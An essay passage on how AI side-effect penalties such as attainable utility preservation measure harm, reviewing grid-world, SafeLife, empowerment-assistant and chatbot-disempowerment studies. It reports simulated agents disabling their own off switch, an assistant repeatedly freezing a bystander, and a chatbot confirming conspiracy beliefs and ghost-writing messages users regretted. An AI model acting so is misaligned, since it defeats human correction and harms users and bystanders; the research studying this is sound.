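The half of patients who recover on strong antibiotics do better than they would have with no treatment. The other half do better only if they would otherwise have died, which is true of at most a sixth of all patients. Strong antibiotics therefore help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest. The exact share is unknown because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

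Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones by the same margin. They are better for everyone who would have developed extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, and for anyone who recovers without side effects instead of with them. So a doctor who wants to harm as few patients as possible should move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, because they develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis instead of keeping the latent kind. By the same reasoning, the doctor should then go back to no treatment.

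The cycle arises because this rule counts how many patients do worse but not how much worse, so escaping death counts the same as escaping some nausea. The objection is therefore weaker against Richens and colleagues' own formula, which includes the size of each harm. If the default stays fixed, the formula gives each treatment a single score, and ranking treatments by a single score cannot produce a cycle. Even if the default becomes whichever treatment the doctor last chose, a switch scores better under the formula only when it raises expected utility, so a series of such switches can never lead back to the start.

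Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare treatments by expected utility alone, which also avoids cycles. But the ranking then depends on the utilities someone assigns. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with an average of 6, ahead of weak ones with 5 and no treatment with about 4.2. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment comes first with about 6.7, and strong antibiotics come last with 5. Both scales put the outcomes in the same order and differ mainly in the gap in value between drug-resistant and latent tuberculosis.

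People's own judgments can also seem to form a cycle, as the philosopher Alastair Norcross argued. Most people think that one early death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. They also seem to think that five million headaches are worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death by driving to buy painkillers. But they would think that exposing five million people to the same risk from a poisonous gas is worse than one early death. Beckers and colleagues reply that the cycle is only apparent, because people treat the familiar risk of driving as almost nothing and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. A machine that copied both reactions would give very different penalties for the same chance of death.

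## How well option-based penalties match human judgments

Researchers could test whether an option-based penalty matches human judgments by scoring a set of events with the penalty and asking people how much harm each event did. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in a machine's own ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. In the main AUP experiments, researchers instead chose certain side effects beforehand and tested whether the penalty prevented them.

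### Side effects that the designers chose

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, where a simulated robot moves one square at a time. Each world contained one side effect that they wanted it to avoid:

- **Options.** The robot pushes a crate into a corner, where it will stay for good.
- **Damage.** The robot bumps into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction.** The robot disables its own off switch.
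- **Offset.** The robot rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back.
- **Interference.** The robot stops a pallet that is on its way to a person.

With random auxiliary goals, AUP avoided all five. A robot without a penalty avoided only the last two. Relative reachability, which penalises making states of the world harder to reach, failed in Correction and Offset. Five random goals were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. However, the version that passed every test had a perfect model of each world, and a version that learned from experience still disabled its off switch.

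The researchers gave the robot 1 point for finishing its task and took away 2 for the side effect, whatever it was, so trapping a crate counted as being as bad as running into a person, which hardly anyone would accept. The person was little more than another object and vanished when the robot touched it. Nothing in the grid represented pain or injury, so the robot's success in Damage is evidence that AUP discourages irreversible changes, but not that it would treat hurting someone as worse than trapping a crate.

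Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test. SafeLife extends Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A program moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells, and a small disturbance can spread far. Wainwright and Eckersley thought AUP needed more research before anyone could use it in such a large, changing world.

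In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. The program first explored at random while a neural network learned to summarise each view of the game as one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number as high as possible. The program's real task was to create grey cells or remove red ones, and the researchers counted any disturbance of green cells as a side effect. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

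| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, with few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty, based on how far the grid had changed from its starting state, protected green cells better than AUP in two of the tasks. But the program earned less reward with this penalty, and usually none when yellow cells kept appearing. The researchers' score also measured physical change, since it compared the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have formed if the program had not interfered. In worlds where little else moved, a penalty on change was bound to do well, so its success is weaker evidence than it seems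 against Turner's theory that physical change is the wrong thing to measure.

Turner and colleagues justified the score by stipulating that the true goal includes people's preferences about the green patterns. They could as easily have chosen the yellow ones. Such a choice is hard to avoid because, according to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), a measure of side effects that works in many settings is difficult to define. But because the score depends on this choice, the results cannot show whether AUP penalises what people would call harm.

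### Side effects that people tolerate

In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) surveyed people online about the side effects of a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and of a self-driving car that gives its passengers a rough ride. Each survey had 180 usable responses.

About 77 per cent of respondents would tolerate the wet wall. For the car, 88 per cent would tolerate bumps from driving fast over potholes, but only 57 per cent would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. People could tolerate a side effect and still care about it. Around half said it would not affect their trust in the machine, but 34 per cent said it might affect their trust in the robot if the problem continued, and 43 per cent said the same about the car. About three quarters were willing to protect the wall with a sheet, and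 64 per cent of those would pay 10 dollars for it.

A passenger whose car brakes hard still arrives with the same options as before, so the narrow reading of the option-based account gives no penalty. People's lower tolerance for hard braking suggests that they care about discomfort, though they may also have taken the braking as a sign that the car could crash.

The surveys can't show how people compare discomfort with a lost option, because none of the side effects clearly removed an option. Researchers could add a car that gives a smooth ride but uses so much of its battery that the passenger can't go out again that evening. They would also need to ask how much harm each car did, since people may tolerate some harm from a useful machine.

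### Helping one person at another's expense

Some researchers want machines to increase people's abilities, not just preserve the machines' own. Yuqing Du and colleagues, and later Vivek Myers and colleagues in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), designed assistants that try to increase a user's empowerment, or influence over future states. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues explain in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) that such an assistant does not need to work out what the user wants. A user who can bring about many different futures can choose among them herself. This should appeal to the many people who will give up money to make a decision themselves.

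These assistants usually maximise a variant called effective empowerment, which depends on how a person actually behaves rather than on the most influence she could have. If a woman always stays in her study, knowing her actions doesn't help predict where she will be, so by the exact formula her effective empowerment is zero whether or not a robot locks the door. The variant therefore misses the loss of some options she has never used.

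Yang and colleagues studied how an assistant affects people it is not trying to help. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a target square, which moved whenever they reached it. One kind of assistant tried to increase the user's empowerment, while another inferred the user's goal and tried to help with it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

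| What the assistant could do | Assistant that increases the user's empowerment | Assistant that infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two assistants was statistically significant only in the last two rows. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it could. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to pursue. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. In some layouts where the assistant could only push boxes, it pushed them towards the bystander's target and then stood on the target.

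In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. People may not agree about such cases either. In Kopec and Bruner's dictator game, fewer than half of the players said that giving a recipient nothing harmed them.

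The obvious fix is to measure the bystander's abilities too. Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer targets. The researchers had weighted the two people equally, and they acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to put first. A designer using Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, which counts the goals a person could achieve, has to make the same decision.

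Yang and colleagues also note that a penalty based on reachable states can miss a loss of control. Suppose an assistant opens a door for someone several times a day, but only when it chooses. She can still get to every room, so no state has become unreachable, but her own actions no longer determine when she gets there. Measuring empowerment would capture that loss. We can't learn from simulated bystanders whether people would call it harm.

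### Conversations that users rate highly

Real users of AI systems provide some evidence about losses of control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might disempower the user in one of three ways:

- The assistant could distort her beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that government agents are following her.
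- She could hand over her moral judgments, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the answer.
- She could hand over important actions, for example by sending a message to her partner exactly as the assistant wrote it.

The researchers used another AI model to rate the conversations, and over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Even the most common kind of severe case, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in only about one conversation in 1,300. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle contained a moderate or severe case of any kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

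Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and it sometimes ranked the more disempowering answer higher. They suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but also that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

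A thumbs-up is weak evidence that nothing bad happened, because people usually give it before they see the consequences. Some users sent messages the assistant had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories it had confirmed, and most of them went on believing the theories, which left them poorly placed to object. If a designer used ratings like these to decide which losses a penalty should cover, the machine could learn to ignore losses that people overlook or even welcome.

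However, the study does not measure lost ability. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether her judgments and actions fit her own values. By this definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is not disempowered, although he has lost most of his options. Someone who sends a message written by an assistant could still have written her own. Her regret may be over the damaged relationship, which an option-based account can count as a lost option, or over the feeling that she did not speak for herself, which such an account can't easily explain.

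Sharma and colleagues also say that losing a skill is not always disempowering. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS. She may not mind the loss if she can still get wherever she wants to go.

### Repairing the mismatches

An option-based penalty can fail to match human judgments by missing a harm or penalising a change that nobody minds. A designer might try to repair it by changing the goals, the baseline or the person whose abilities it measures. The table covers each repair for AUP.

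| Mismatch | Change the goals | Change the baseline | Measure someone else's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses brief pain | Helps very little | No | Not on the narrow reading |
| Misses deception | Helps if true beliefs are a goal | No | Helps if the deception leads to bad plans |
| Misses a bystander's loss | Unreliable | Can change the result | Yes, but someone has to weigh the people involved |
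| Penalises closing unwanted options | Yes | Only if they would have closed anyway | Only if it uses that person's goals |
| Penalises gains in ability | Only by leaving out the goals that benefit | Only if they would have happened anyway | Yes, if it counts only people's losses |

AUP gives brief pain little weight, even when the designer includes comfort as an auxiliary goal. Suppose a car has an auxiliary goal worth 1 for every second that the passenger is comfortable. With a discount of 0.996 per second, a ride that stayed comfortable forever would be worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250. A jolt that spoils one second lowers this by 0.4 per cent, to 249. The change is small because AUP measures how well the car could still meet the goal, and the car can make the passenger comfortable again almost immediately. To give the jolt more weight, the designer would have to penalise the pain itself, in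 addition to any loss of ability.

**Deception.** If a user falsely believes that her neighbours are spying on her, the best plan available to her may be as good as before, so a penalty based on that plan could miss the harm. A penalty based on how well she could do by acting on her beliefs could count it, since she may lose several friendships. But this works only when a false belief leads to worse plans. His friends' contempt might never lead Nagel's betrayed man to make a worse plan, so the designer would have to include true beliefs among the man's goals.

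**Unwanted options.** A penalty that uses random goals may count the loss of the ability to navigate by the stars, even if people don't want that ability. Using goals that people might have, as individual power does, would fix this. But the designer would then need to know something about what people want, which random goals were meant to avoid.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give an example in which ignoring what people want is dangerous. A machine that runs a chemical plant is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Increasing the penalty does not help, because the machine would then shut the plant down.

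**Gains in ability.** In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues argued that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the plant discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The plant should use it, but a penalty on all changes would discourage this. Penalizing only losses of ability would solve this problem, but in the grid worlds, a version of AUP that did so disabled its off switch.

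A designer could penalise gains in the machine's abilities and losses in people's abilities. A robot could then free the trapped bystander without a penalty for increasing her options, but would still have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Some conflicts would remain, because a machine may need new abilities before it can help anyone.

### How close the match has to be

Defenders of AUP can accept many of these mismatches, because they have a more limited aim than measuring harm accurately. In *Reframing Impact* (2019), the series of essays that sets out the theory of impact, Turner asked how to avert "catastrophic incentives". In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues write that designers can accept a robot that wastes time pacing the factory floor, but not one that makes the true task impossible to do well. The case for AUP runs roughly as follows:

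1. A catastrophe makes almost everyone less able to achieve almost any goal.
2. A machine that causes one will therefore usually change its own ability to achieve random goals.
3. So a penalty on such changes can discourage catastrophes that nobody thought to list.
4. If people can still correct the machine, they can deal with smaller harms afterwards.

The second step is the weakest. A meteor would damage the machine along with everyone else, but a chemical plant could poison a town downstream and keep all its own abilities. The SafeLife paper acknowledges that a machine may have distant effects that do not show up in its auxiliary goals. The argument works better for a machine that takes power from people, since AUP also penalises gains in ability. The first step also has exceptions. If a pollutant left millions of people in constant pain but able to work, most people would call it a catastrophe,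 but the narrow reading would not count it as one.

The fourth step does little to help someone who has been permanently injured. AUP also gives limited protection while a machine is still learning. The SafeLife paper notes that the machine can make serious mistakes during this period.

Lindner and colleagues argue that designers cannot avoid deciding which changes are good or bad. Defenders of option-based penalties can reply that five random goals were enough in a grid world and that a single goal worked in SafeLife. But random goals can concern only what the machine represents. If its description of a room includes the furniture but not whether anyone is in pain, no random goal will be about pain. The SafeLife results are also hard to extrapolate from, because four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one, which surprised the researchers.

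The choice of baseline also depends on values. Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but for a machine driving on a motorway it probably means a crash. Even where doing nothing is safe, the designer has to decide what the machine should undo. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase, so we want the robot to close it. But the baseline that stops a robot from putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt also gives this robot no reason to close the door. To tell the cases apart, the designer has to know that saving the vase was the goal of one task, while opening the door was only a means of completing the other.

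The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and reducing it until the machine does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be very narrow, in which case a single reduction could take the machine from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In SafeLife, a strength of 0.1 worked, 0.5 made the program more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. The researchers chose their settings on one task and used them on the others, so the useful range was at least wide enough to cover four versions of the same game.

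Designers who measure harm by outcomes also have to make such choices. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise a treatment according to how many patients would do better under an alternative. In their example, four patients each receive treatment twice. Operating both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Using medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the rate of harm from a half to a quarter. The method doesn't require a list of abilities, but designers still have to choose the reference treatment and how heavily to weight harm. They also have to assume how each patient's results under the two treatments are related, which they can't learn from the data.

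Lindner and colleagues also suggest having a machine ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is high. Penalizing something harmless would then matter less, because the chemical plant could ask before removing carbon dioxide from the air, and someone could tell it to go ahead. But the car would not ask about a jolt that barely changed its score, even if the jolt gave its passenger a headache for the rest of the day.
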